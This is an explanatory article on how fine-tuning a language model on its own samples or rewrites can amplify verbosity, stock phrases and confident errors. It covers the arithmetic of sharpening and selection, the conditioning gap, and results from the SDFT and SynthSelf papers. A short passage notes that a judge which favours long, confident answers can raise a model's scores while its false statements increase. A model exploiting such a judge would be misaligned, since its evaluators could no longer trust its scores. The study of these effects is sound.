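# How training a language model on its own rewritten outputs can amplify verbosity, stock phrases and confident errors

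## What self-training is, and why it can change a model at all

Self-training means further training a language model on text it wrote itself. The text may be the model's answers to a list of questions, its rewording of answers that people supplied, or the best of several attempts. Developers do this because human-written answers are expensive, and because training on someone else's prose tends to damage abilities the model already has. Training on answers in the model's own words usually does less damage.

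As a side effect, self-training has made some models wordier, more likely to repeat stock phrases, or more confident than their accuracy warrants. In other experiments, these changes did not appear, or the model made fewer errors than before. Any change is surprising, because a model that learns only from its own text seems to receive no new information.

### How a model writes and how training changes it

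A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the answer so far, the model computes a score for every token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over a vast number of possible answers to any prompt.

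Two common settings change the draw. Temperature, written T, divides every score before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower one widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a higher one narrows them. Top-p truncation ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked ones whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95, and ignores the rest. If one token holds 96%, only that token is kept. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses software that applies temperature before truncation, so a low temperature also makes the truncation more severe.

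Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given answers to given prompts. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training tries to lower this loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log pθ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a high probability, and a lot if the model gave it a very low one. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which a small change to θ increases that quantity fastest. Training uses the gradient of the loss to lower it in many small steps.

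Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen reference model. Several methods below also need to measure how much two distributions differ, usually with the KL divergence. This is the average, over draws from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. It is zero only when the distributions are the same.

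### Where the training text comes from

A self-generated target is a training answer written by the model that then trains on it. The simplest kind is a plain sample. Zhang and colleagues gave a model about 10,000 programming problems, recorded one solution to each, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and ran SFT on the rest without checking whether any program worked. SFT on a fixed set of answers that the model generated beforehand is called offline self-distillation.

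A rewrite is a training target that the model writes while it can see an earlier answer, a critique or a reference solution. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the model an instruction and a reference answer, and told it to write its own response using the reference as a guide. They then trained the model to give that response when shown only the instruction. For mathematics problems, they checked the response's final result against the reference and trained on the reference answer instead if the two disagreed.

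That comparison is a small example of selection, which means keeping or favouring some of a model's outputs using a filter, a judge or a reward. Rejection sampling, the simplest form, generates answers, discards those that fail a check and trains the model on the rest. DPO also involves selection when the model wrote both answers in the pair.

On-policy self-distillation trains a model to match next-token probabilities instead of a finished answer. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), one model acts as both student and teacher. The student gets only the problem, say the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and writes an answer. The teacher is a copy of the same model whose prompt also contains a worked solution ending in 14. The teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in the student's answer, without writing anything itself, and training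 pulls the student's probabilities towards those. The student thus learns how to continue its own text, even after a mistake, whereas a student trained on rewrites practises only on text that the better-informed copy wrote.

### Exact samples give no direction

Suppose a developer samples answers at temperature 1, without truncation, and trains on all of them with SFT. For a given prompt, the expected push on the parameters is the gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over the model's own draws. Writing p(y) for the probability of answer y and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters:

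E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y)

= Σ p(y) · ∇p(y) / p(y)

= Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The second line uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm. The last line holds because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

For example, suppose a model can give only two answers, A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Training on a sample of A raises A's score relative to B's by an amount proportional to 0.4, which is 1 minus A's probability. Training on a sample of B lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.6. The average change is zero (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0) because A is sampled more often, but each sample of A changes the score less.

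Zhang and colleagues use this derivation. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) also uses it and carefully states its limits. The derivation concerns the expected update at the current parameters. Finite samples, the optimiser and restrictions on which parameters can change all add noise, so the result rules out a systematic drift but not other kinds of change. Little changes after the first step, when the stored answers come from a slightly older version of the model. With enough stored answers, the best possible fit is still that older version, so training pulls the model back to where it began.

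Steady growth in length, in the use of a phrase or in confidence therefore must have a cause beyond the model writing its own training data. The main candidates are settings that sharpen the distribution, selection among answers, extra information in the teacher's prompt, and chance.

### Sharpening

Sharpening makes likely outputs more likely and unlikely ones rarer, without adding new information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines it as any process that shifts a model towards its higher-confidence responses. Sampling at a temperature below 1 does this directly, and supervised fine-tuning on the samples then builds the shift into the model's parameters. *A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with an ideal fit, each round multiplies the model's scores by the training temperature divided by the sampling temperature. With training at 1 and sampling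 at 0.7, the factor is about 1.43.

Suppose a model either ends an answer with a stock sentence, such as an offer of further help, or leaves it out, and that it includes the sentence 60% of the time. Each round, the model samples at temperature 0.7 and the student reproduces the data exactly. Sampling at temperature T raises probabilities to the power 1/T, so each round divides the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), by 0.7. The odds start at 1.5, which gives log-odds of 0.405. After five rounds the log-odds are 0.405 / 0.7⁵, or 2.41, which corresponds to a probability of about 92%. A sentence that starts at 40% has log-odds of −0.405 and falls to about 8% over the same five rounds.

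The outcome in the example depends on whether the phrase starts above or below 50%. Whole phrases in a real model will not follow this arithmetic exactly, because the model chooses among more than two options, so the dividing line need not be 50%, and because temperature acts on one token at a time. The common phrase still becomes more common, though, and its growth still speeds up. In the example, it gains four percentage points in the first round and more than seven in the fifth.

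Truncation also sharpens the distribution, and more abruptly. Zhang and colleagues worked out that training on data from a truncated distribution pushes down the score of every token outside the retained group, in proportion to the token's current probability. This push never quite stops, because the target probability is zero and no finite score produces a probability of zero. If a model chooses between two closings and uses one of them 4% of the time, a threshold of 0.95 would remove that closing from the data in the first round.

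Making a model's likeliest answers even likelier helps if they are also its best ones. Li and colleagues alternated sampling and SFT with no check on correctness, starting at a temperature of 0.6 and rising to 1. On six mathematics benchmarks, one model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 22.7% without training, at the best decoding temperature, to 39.5%. Gains that large were not typical, and for seven of the nine starting models the confidence interval for the overall improvement included zero. Li and colleagues also warn that cooling can reinforce confident errors as readily as correct choices. This follows from the arithmetic, since the procedure raises the probability of whatever the model already favours without checking whether it is true.

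Their experiments also show a limit of the worked example. If training only rescaled the scores, the most likely token at each point would stay the same, but it changed at seven of the 240 points they compared. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so fitting one answer also changes its predictions elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues showed that the change can come more from the altered probabilities than from the quality of the answers. They sampled programs at a temperature of 2, which flattens the distribution, and without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish. Training on these outputs still raised the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt from 42.4% to 48.1%, provided that truncation removed unlikely tokens when the trained model wrote its answers.

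### Selection

A phrase that most answers lack becomes common through a judge that favors it. Suppose the phrase appears in 5% of answers. Each round, the model writes two answers to every prompt, a judge keeps one, and the student again reproduces the kept data exactly. When only one answer contains the phrase, the judge picks that answer 70% of the time.

Both answers contain the phrase with probability p², and then the kept answer contains it too. Exactly one contains it with probability 2p(1 − p), and the judge keeps the phrase in 70% of those cases. Adding the two gives the share in the next round:

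p' = p² + 1.4p(1 − p)

This is the two-candidate case of a general formula in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024). The phrase's share of answers, p, gains 0.4p(1 − p) per round. While the phrase is rare, its share grows by nearly 40% of its current value each round. Starting from 5%, it reaches about 23% after five rounds and about 68% after ten. If the judge tossed a coin instead, the factor 1.4 would become 1 and the share would stay at 5%.

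| Round | 60% phrase, sampling at 0.7 | 40% phrase, sampling at 0.7 | 5% phrase, sampling at 0.7 | 5% phrase, judge picks it 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% | under 0.1% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% | under 0.1% | 17.4% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% | 23.1% |

Sharpening strengthens only what is already common, while selection can also spread what is rare. Selection cannot introduce a phrase that the model never produces, because a share of zero stays at zero under the rule. When a rare verbal habit becomes common, the method used to choose among the answers is therefore the first likely cause to check.

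The two forces can also work against each other. If the model in the example sampled at temperature 0.7 before the judge chose, cooling would cut the phrase from 5% to 1.5%, and the judge's mild preference would raise it only to about 2%. A stronger preference or more candidates could reverse the outcome. If four answers are sampled at temperature 1 and the judge always picks one with the phrase when there is one, the phrase rises from 5% to 18.5% in one round.

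The rule applies regardless of why the judge picks those answers. Suppose the judge selects for thoroughness and gives the phrase itself no weight. If thorough answers contain the phrase more often, answers with the phrase will still win more than their share of comparisons, and the phrase will become more common along with thoroughness.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model repeatedly trained only on selected samples ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs it could produce at the start, assuming it can fit any distribution. Each round raises the expected reward (strictly, the expectation of its exponential) by at least an amount proportional to its variance. They also showed that, with a very large number of candidates per prompt, t rounds of selection and retraining give the same result as maximising the reward minus a KL penalty of weight 1/t for departing from the original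 model. DPO, a preference-training method, derives from an objective of that form. The penalty weakens as rounds accumulate, so a preference that looks harmless after one round may not be harmless after ten. Adding data from a fixed reference source at each round keeps the distance from the best model bounded, although the average reward still rises above its starting level.

Selection can help or harm, depending on what it rewards. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) analysed simple generators that predict each word from the few words before it. Republishing text that merely reflected existing statistics removed any structure longer than the generator's memory, but selecting for a quality the generator could not supply by itself preserved such structure.

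### The conditioning gap

The zero-gradient result assumes that the answers are sampled from the same distribution that training adjusts. Rewrites violate this assumption because the teacher samples from p(y | x, c), where c is the reference answer, critique or solution in its prompt, while SFT raises p(y | x), the probability of the same answer without c. The average gradient is then no longer zero, even at temperature 1 with no filter. The conditioning gap is this difference between the teacher's prompt, which includes c, and the student's, which does not.

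The student learns the manner of the teacher's answers as well as their content. A teacher that can see the solution has no reason to hesitate or try a second approach, so its answers rarely do either. The student learns to write the same way about problems whose solutions it does not have. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures the richness of the extra context by how much it reduces uncertainty about a correct response. In its mathematics experiments, richer context made the teacher's answers shorter and less hedged. Other kinds of context could have other effects. For example, a teacher given a critique might open its reply by conceding a fault, and a student trained on that reply might concede faults that nobody had pointed out.

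On-policy self-distillation trains the student on its own text, which removes one mismatch, but another remains because the student learns to match probabilities from a copy of the model that has been given the solution. Zhao and colleagues found that the two copies disagreed mostly on a small set of stylistic tokens, and much more on these than on mathematically meaningful ones. Without a correction, much of the training would have gone toward matching style, so they capped how much any single vocabulary entry could contribute to the loss at each position.

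The direction of the KL divergence also matters. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes the version with the teacher's distribution first as mass-covering, meaning that the student must give some probability to every output that is plausible under the teacher's distribution. The version with the student's distribution first is mode-seeking, so the student may learn one of the teacher's habits and drop the others. Mode-seeking training can therefore narrow a model's output even if the teacher's distribution is broad.

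### Chance loss of rare outputs

A finite set of samples never matches the distribution exactly. If a phrase has probability p of appearing in each of M independent draws, the chance that it appears in none of them is (1 − p)^M. An opening that the model uses once in a thousand answers has a 37% chance of not appearing in a batch of 1,000. In a batch of 10,000, that chance falls to about one in 22,000.

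Riis shows that simple word-frequency models, retrained on their own output, follow the same mathematics as the drift of gene variants in a small population. The expected frequency of a rare form stays the same between rounds, which agrees with the zero-gradient result, but by chance the form becomes more common in some runs and disappears in others. If each round replaces all the old text and the model gives unseen words a probability of zero, a lost form cannot return. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the parameters as taking a random walk, with steps that shrink as the sample size grows and vanish when it is infinite. Model collapse, the degradation of models trained repeatedly on model-generated data, begins with this loss of rare content.

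Chance is a weak explanation for the rise of a common phrase. With 1,000 answers per round, chance would typically move the share of a closing phrase used in 60% of answers up or down by about 3.5 percentage points over five rounds, compared with the 32-point gain in the sharpening example. Chance is also less likely to remove a phrase completely from a language model than from a table of word counts, because the softmax gives every token some probability.

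Small samples do consistently reduce variety. If a student were trained on a single sampled answer per prompt and fitted it perfectly, it would give that answer every time. Shared parameters and a brief training run normally prevent this, but fitting the same answer repeatedly brings the student closer to it. Sumit and colleagues traced most of the sharpening in their five-round confidence experiment to fitting each answer twice. In a single run without repetition or truncation, the model's output stayed about as unpredictable as before.

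*On-Policy Distillation*, from Thinking Machines, reports a result that fits the theory less well. Qwen3-32B generated answers to a broad set of chat prompts at temperature 1, and the same model was then trained on those unedited answers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its score on a test of instruction following fell at every practical learning rate. The tentative explanation is that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so each update changes the model a little, and the stored answers no longer quite match what it would now produce. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model can keep the same overall unpredictability and still get worse at following instructions. But it shows that a zero expected gradient does not guarantee a harmless training run.

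### Measuring length, stock phrases and error

Length is the easiest of the three traits to measure. Researchers count tokens or words over a fixed set of prompts, and should keep the sampling settings and maximum length the same before and after training. They also need to measure quality, because a word count doesn't distinguish padding from substance. Automated judges need care here because they often favour longer answers, which is one reason some training recipes include length penalties.

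Researchers usually measure stock phrases by counting the words and phrases on a list. Kim and colleagues, for example, count ten markers of uncertainty, including "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". This method is transparent and easy to repeat, but it misses any habit that isn't on the list, and it can miscount words such as "likely" or "check" that have other uses. Comparing the frequencies of all short word sequences before and after training can catch new habits, but it produces many false alarms. The unit of counting also matters. A closing sentence occurs once per answer, so the natural measure is the share of answers that contain it. A verbal tic can occur anywhere, so if answers double in length, its count per answer doubles even when its rate per thousand words stays the same.

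Measuring factual error requires comparing a model's answers with the truth. Multiple-choice tests and questions with known answers can be scored automatically, but for free text, a checker has to break the answer into separate claims and verify each one. Longer answers contain more claims, so they can have more errors per answer even if the error rate per claim is the same. Yang and colleagues measured knowledge and helpfulness separately. They tested knowledge with question sets such as MMLU and TruthfulQA, and measured helpfulness by how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to those of an older model on 805 instructions.

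Showing that errors are confident also requires measuring calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Confidence can be measured from the probability the model assigns to its answer or from the certainty expressed in its text, and the two can differ. Sumit and colleagues found that confidence rose while accuracy stayed almost unchanged, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

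These traits do not change together, so measuring one does not show how the others have changed. In the mathematics experiments of Kim and colleagues, training on answers written with access to the solution made the model's answers both shorter and less accurate, so a measure of verbosity alone would have shown an improvement. Thinking Machines points to earlier findings that a student model can learn its teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. A single preference score is not enough to detect such cases, because a judge that favours long, confident answers can give a model higher scores even as it makes more false statements.

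## Rewriting a training set in the model's own words

Fine-tuning can damage a model's old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the gap between the training answers and the text the model would have written itself. In 2024 they published a rewriting method called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In January 2026 another group gave the same name to a procedure in which the model never writes out a rewrite. The labels offline SDFT (2024) and on-policy SDFT (2026) distinguish the two.

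### The 2024 recipe

The rewriting prompt includes the dataset's answer under the heading "Reference Answer" and the instruction "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." A variant for mathematics ends with an instruction to think step by step.

In mathematics, the original answer replaces any rewrite that ends in a different result. This keeps wrong results out, but the original answers that remain are for the problems the model had most trouble restating. The training set therefore has the model's style on easy problems and the dataset's style on hard ones. The program checks only the final answer, so a rewrite that reaches the right number by faulty steps stays in the training set.

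Yang and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training sets included OpenFunctions (writing calls to software functions), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MagiCoder (programming). The helpfulness test was AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After original answers | After rewrites |
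|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFunctions | OpenFunctions | 19.6% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| OpenFunctions | HumanEval (programming) | 13.4% | 9.8% | 15.2% |
| OpenFunctions | GSM8K | 29.4% | 21.5% | 29.1% |
| OpenFunctions | AlpacaEval win rate | 66.0% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 29.4% | 31.9% | 34.4% |
| GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate | 66.0% | 23.4% | 66.7% |
| MagiCoder | AlpacaEval win rate | 66.0% | 76.5% | 76.1% |

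HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the fall from 13.4% to 9.8% means 16 problems solved instead of 22. The model trained on rewrites solved 25. The arithmetic result is more reliable because GSM8K's test set has more than a thousand questions. Training on function calls lowered the GSM8K score by about eight points with the original answers and by almost nothing with rewrites.

### How much of the win rate is chat style

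Training on GSM8K's own answers cut the AlpacaEval win rate from 66.0% to 23.4%, while training on rewrites left it at 66.7%. This 43-point gap is by far the largest effect in the table, and a good part of it is probably due to style. Scores on general-knowledge tests barely changed under either kind of training, so the model had not forgotten much. GSM8K's answers are a few terse lines of arithmetic, so a model trained on them five times may well answer everything tersely, and automated judges tend to prefer fuller answers.

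The MagiCoder result supports the same conclusion. Ordinary training on programming answers raised the win rate by ten points, though it is hard to see why programming lessons would make a better general assistant. With a newer starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary training on OpenFunctions also raised the win rate, from 75.3% to 79.8%, while training on rewrites raised it to 82.2%. So the collapse depends on both the style of the training answers and the starting model.

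The safety results have the same weakness, so they are not fully separate confirmation. Training on GSM8K's original answers lowered the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 99.8% to 82.1%, while training on rewrites lowered it to 87.1%. Yang and colleagues scored safety by matching keywords, so a change in how the model words a refusal could also affect the score.

Style can't explain all of the damage, since GSM8K accuracy depends on getting the number right. Most likely, the way the model presented its answers changed a lot and its ability declined to a lesser extent. A win rate corrected for length would have helped to separate the two effects, as would asking the damaged model for fuller answers.

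The method is meant to keep the model's chat style, but it also adds the model's habits to data that lacked them. One dataset answer names three types of machine learning in one 14-word sentence. The rewrite opens with "I can name three types of machine learning algorithms as follows" and runs to about 170 words, with a paragraph for each type. For an instruction that requires a function call as a single string, the rewrite adds a heading and an explanation. These are two of five published examples, and some of the other rewrites are about as long as the originals, so they don't establish how much longer rewrites are on average.

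One of the arithmetic rewrites, an answer to a problem about washing cars, begins "Here is the response:". The phrase is odd there because it replies to the rewriting prompt, which will never be in the trained model's input.

### Rewrites that no program can check

Yang and colleagues also rewrote general instruction sets, where most questions have no final number to compare. Training on the rewrites again produced higher win rates than training on the originals, though a higher win rate doesn't guarantee that the rewrites were true. The rates were 65.1% against 27.6% for Alpaca, 61.6% against 22.1% for Dolly, and 59.4% against 41.3% for LIMA.

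The rewrite in the published LIMA example contains errors. The question is how slicing works in Python, and the model was given an original answer that explains the syntax correctly. Its rewrite adds that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements of a list, when it returns only the second-to-last element. It also adds that `a[1:3:2]` returns the elements at positions 1, 3 and 5, when it returns only the one at position 1. These false statements are worded as confidently as the rest of the answer, and SFT raises their probability just as it raises that of the true ones. This is only one example, but it shows how longer rewrites can introduce errors.

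Agreement among a model's answers can partly replace a checker. In *GATES*, Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026) had a small model answer each mathematics question eight times with a source document in its prompt. The model then trained, without the document, only on responses that gave the most common final answer, and only when at least four of the eight agreed on it. Its accuracy without the document rose from 46% to 62% on 50 held-out questions.

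But agreement measures only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time still passes. Stein and colleagues even took the "correct" answers for the held-out questions from a larger model's majority vote. The method also needs short final answers so that it can count matches, and an explanation of Python slicing doesn't have one.

### The on-policy version

On-policy SDFT comes from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. It is a form of on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher's extra help is a demonstration c, introduced in its prompt as an example of a response to the question x. Training lowers the divergence between the student's distribution over answers y and the teacher's:

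L(θ) = KL( πθ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) ) = E[ log πθ(y | x) − log π(y | x, c) ]

Here πθ is the student, π is the teacher, and the average is over answers the student generates. The loss is high when the student gives high probability to answers that are unlikely given the demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues show that lowering this loss amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of log π(y | x, c) − log πk(y | x), where πk is the current student. The more the demonstration raises an answer's probability, the higher its reward. In practice, they got better results with the KL divergence reversed, with the teacher first, and computed over the whole vocabulary at each token.

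The method needs a teacher that gives right answers while staying close to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both requirements with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca, a test of choosing the correct software call. The model solved 42% of the examples on its own and 100% when acting as the teacher, with a demonstration containing the correct call in its prompt. Because the teacher could have copied that call, they also read 50 of its reasoning traces and found all of them valid.

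The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained with ordinary SFT on the same demonstrations. The teacher's figure measures how far the student's target is from the base model, not how far the student moved.

After training on tool use, on-policy SDFT scored 70.6% on the new task, against 63.2% for ordinary SFT. Its average over six older tests was 65.4%, almost the same as before training, while SFT's fell to 56.0%. In reruns with the same model, SDFT also scored higher than SFT on the new task, but by smaller margins. *iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.1% against 64.9%, and Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)* reports 68.0% against 66.0%. The last two percentages would fit a test of 97 questions, in which case the difference would be two questions.

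Outputs got shorter in the one experiment that measured length. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes long reasoning, on medical answers that contained no reasoning. Ordinary SFT cut its average output from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With on-policy SDFT, the average output fell only to 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

They also taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct facts it could not have known, from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. On questions about the articles, on-policy SDFT got every detail right in 89% of answers, compared with 80% for SFT on question-and-answer pairs. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%. The teacher's prompt contained both the article and a worked answer. With only the article, the 89% score fell to 75%. The test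 did not measure whether errors increased elsewhere, which can happen when training data contains unfamiliar facts.

### "Based on the text", with no text

After this training, some students opened answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...", although their prompts contained no such text or example. Shenfeld and colleagues report that this happened "sometimes" but give no rate.

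The habit arises because the teacher's prompt contains text that the student's doesn't. Suppose the question is which regions an earthquake affected. The teacher's prompt includes an article, so "Based" is a natural first word, and the teacher might give it a probability of 30%. The student's prompt contains only the question, and the student might give "Based" a probability of 1%.

The student now writes its own answer, which begins "The earthquake" rather than "Based on the text". The loss compares the teacher's and student's distributions over the whole vocabulary, including words the student did not choose. With the teacher first in the KL divergence, the push on each token's score equals the teacher's probability minus the student's. At the first position, the upward push on "Based" is 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29.

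After enough such updates, the student begins some answers with "Based". The teacher then predicts the words that follow, and after "Based on the" it strongly favours "text" or "article" because its prompt contains one. The student learns the rest of the phrase from these predictions.

When a user later asks a question without providing an article, the student still opens with the phrase. It learned to do so because the article appeared only in the teacher's prompt during training, and never in the student's.

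The training also reinforces the phrase "based on the text" more consistently than the facts it is supposed to teach. The updates for facts differ from question to question, since one answer concerns Myanmar and the next Texas. The phrase suits every teacher prompt in the set, so the updates that favour it all point in the same direction.

With a frozen teacher, this process copies a habit without amplifying it, because training stops raising the probability of "Based" once the student reaches the teacher's 30%. Shenfeld and colleagues, however, update the teacher's parameters as a moving average of the student's. Suppose the article always adds the same amount to the log-odds of the phrase. Going from 1% to 30% adds 3.75, from −4.60 to −0.85. Once the teacher's parameters include that change, the article adds another 3.75, bringing the log-odds to 2.90, a probability of about 95%. The student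 then moves towards that new target.

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment with this kind of growth. The teacher's prompt held full worked responses to mathematics problems with results in base 9, and at the start the teacher wrote 18% of its calculations in base 9. A student with a frozen teacher ended at 7%. When the teacher followed the student, the share rose with the rate at which it did so, from 20% at a rate of 0.02 to 89% at 0.05 and 100% at 0.25. The habit did not appear when the teacher's prompt held only the final result. The task partly rewarded base 9, so the numbers may not carry over to a useless opening phrase, but at the two higher rates the student clearly used base 9 far more often than its original teacher had.

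Freezing the teacher would be an easy precaution if it didn't lower accuracy, but the evidence on that conflicts. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training with a frozen teacher was stable but gave lower scores, and that training diverged when the current student was the teacher. Thinking Machines found no difference beyond noise between a frozen teacher and a moving-average teacher.

### Masking the first tokens, and other repairs

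Shenfeld and colleagues suppress the phrases by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss. In the earthquake example, this sets the push of 0.29 at the first position to zero. The student still opens with "The earthquake", and after that opening the teacher is much less likely to predict "Based on the text". The researchers report that this did not reduce accuracy.

They also call the mask a heuristic fix and say a principled solution is still an open problem. The mask doesn't remove the cause, because the article is still in the teacher's prompt, and it misses a remark such as "as the passage explains" in the third sentence. A fixed cut-off also discards any useful correction from the opening tokens, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that early tokens teach the student most. They think that as the student's text grows longer, the teacher can predict what comes next more easily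 and corrects it less.

Leaks are easier to filter out in offline rewriting, because the rewrites exist as text that a developer can search. Stein and colleagues use a list of keywords to discard answers that mention the hidden document. A keyword filter has little text to search in on-policy training, because the teacher writes nothing. A better prompt can also prevent many leaks. In *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a project that trains models to turn scientific literature into research ideas, every output referred to the hidden material when the prompt did not guard against it. Five of six protective prompts cut true leaks to between 0% and 2%.

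Training with a better-informed teacher does not always cause leaks. On a benchmark for agents that use tools, *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tracked the share of a student's test transcripts that revealed hidden information and found no increase during training.

Other repairs weaken the teacher's influence throughout the answer. Zhao and colleagues, for example, cap each vocabulary entry's contribution to the loss, but *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) warns that the cap also changes the direction of the correction. Under the loss formula, an entry that hits the cap no longer raises its own probability, while the remaining entries still raise theirs at its expense. The token whose probability the teacher would raise most can therefore become less likely, which helps if that token is "Based" but does harm if it is the first word of a correct method.

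*MASS* (Liu, Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) instead combines the teacher's predictions from several partly hidden versions of one solution, so that no single wording dominates. This should reduce phrases copied from the solution, but it would do less to reduce "Based on the text", which fits any version that still contains some text.

Khamis and colleagues point out that on-policy SDFT always pulls the student all the way to the teacher's prediction. Their method, iSDFT, sets a target between the student's and teacher's predictions at each token and adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. It beat on-policy SDFT in seven of eight combinations of model and task and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.7 points. The researchers did not count leaked phrases. The teacher's influence starts at a quarter of full strength and reaches full strength later in training, after which only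 the penalty counters the pull towards such phrases.

### Small models spoil correct answers

Both kinds of SDFT rely on the model to make good use of an answer in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues found that larger models do this better. On chemistry questions, on-policy SDFT beat ordinary SFT by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by four points with a 7-billion-parameter model, but it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model.

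In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by giving small models correct answers to rewrite, as a stand-in for the teacher's hidden predictions. One prompt included the instruction "Keep the SAME final answer and the SAME format exactly." The rewrites' average accuracy still fell to 60%, whichever prompt they used, and 8.2% of the rewrites dropped the reasoning. Without a filter, a small model would therefore train on its own wrong answers in about 40% of cases, even though the original dataset was correct.

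Their remedy, SynthSelf, uses a slightly larger model from the same family to rewrite the answers. The students are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the rewriter is the 7-billion or 14-billion version. It writes one rewrite per answer, choosing the most likely token at each step. A program discards every rewrite whose final answer differs from the original, and the student trains on the rest with supervised fine-tuning. The student no longer generates these targets itself, but they stay close to its style because both models are from the same family.

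With either rewriter, SynthSelf averaged 56.4% on the new material across three students and four sets of tasks. Ordinary SFT averaged 52.2% and on-policy SDFT 44.1%, even though Koh and colleagues had tuned the number of opening tokens that SDFT masks. On 14 tests of older abilities, the students averaged 42.8% before training, 41.7% after SynthSelf with the smaller rewriter and 40.5% after SFT.

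Some of the gain could come from using a bigger model. To check this, Koh and colleagues had the same larger models answer the questions without seeing the original answers, then trained students on those answers after the same filtering. These students scored 8.5 points lower when the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and 5.7 points lower when the 14-billion-parameter model did, so the original answers contributed to the gain. There was no real difference in medicine, which Koh and colleagues think is because the larger models already knew that material. When on-policy SDFT was given the same prompt as SynthSelf, the gap between the two methods was still about 19 points on new material.

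Using a stronger rewriter from another generation or family did not produce better students overall. Gemma-4-31B preserved the right answer in 99.3% of tool-use rewrites, compared with 84.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. But students trained on Gemma's rewrites scored nearly the same on tool use as those trained on Qwen's (56.0% against 55.7%) and worse in chemistry (60.8% against 66.8%). Koh and colleagues attribute this to the students assigning lower probability to the stronger models' wording. That supports Yang and colleagues' idea that training text should resemble what the student would write, even if another model writes it.

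The filter also helped in every comparison with and without it. The one difference from Yang and colleagues' 2024 rule is that SynthSelf discards a failed example instead of restoring the original answer. Discarding keeps the style uniform but loses about 17% of the tool-use examples, and the lost examples are probably harder than average. Neither rule checks the reasoning. In the multiple-choice sets, the rewriter can see the correct letter and only has to copy it, so a score of 99% there is weak evidence that the explanation above the letter is sound.

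Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be noise. SynthSelf also did not always score highest. With the 7-billion-parameter rewriter, the largest student scored 61.9% on tool use, compared with 66.0% after ordinary SFT.

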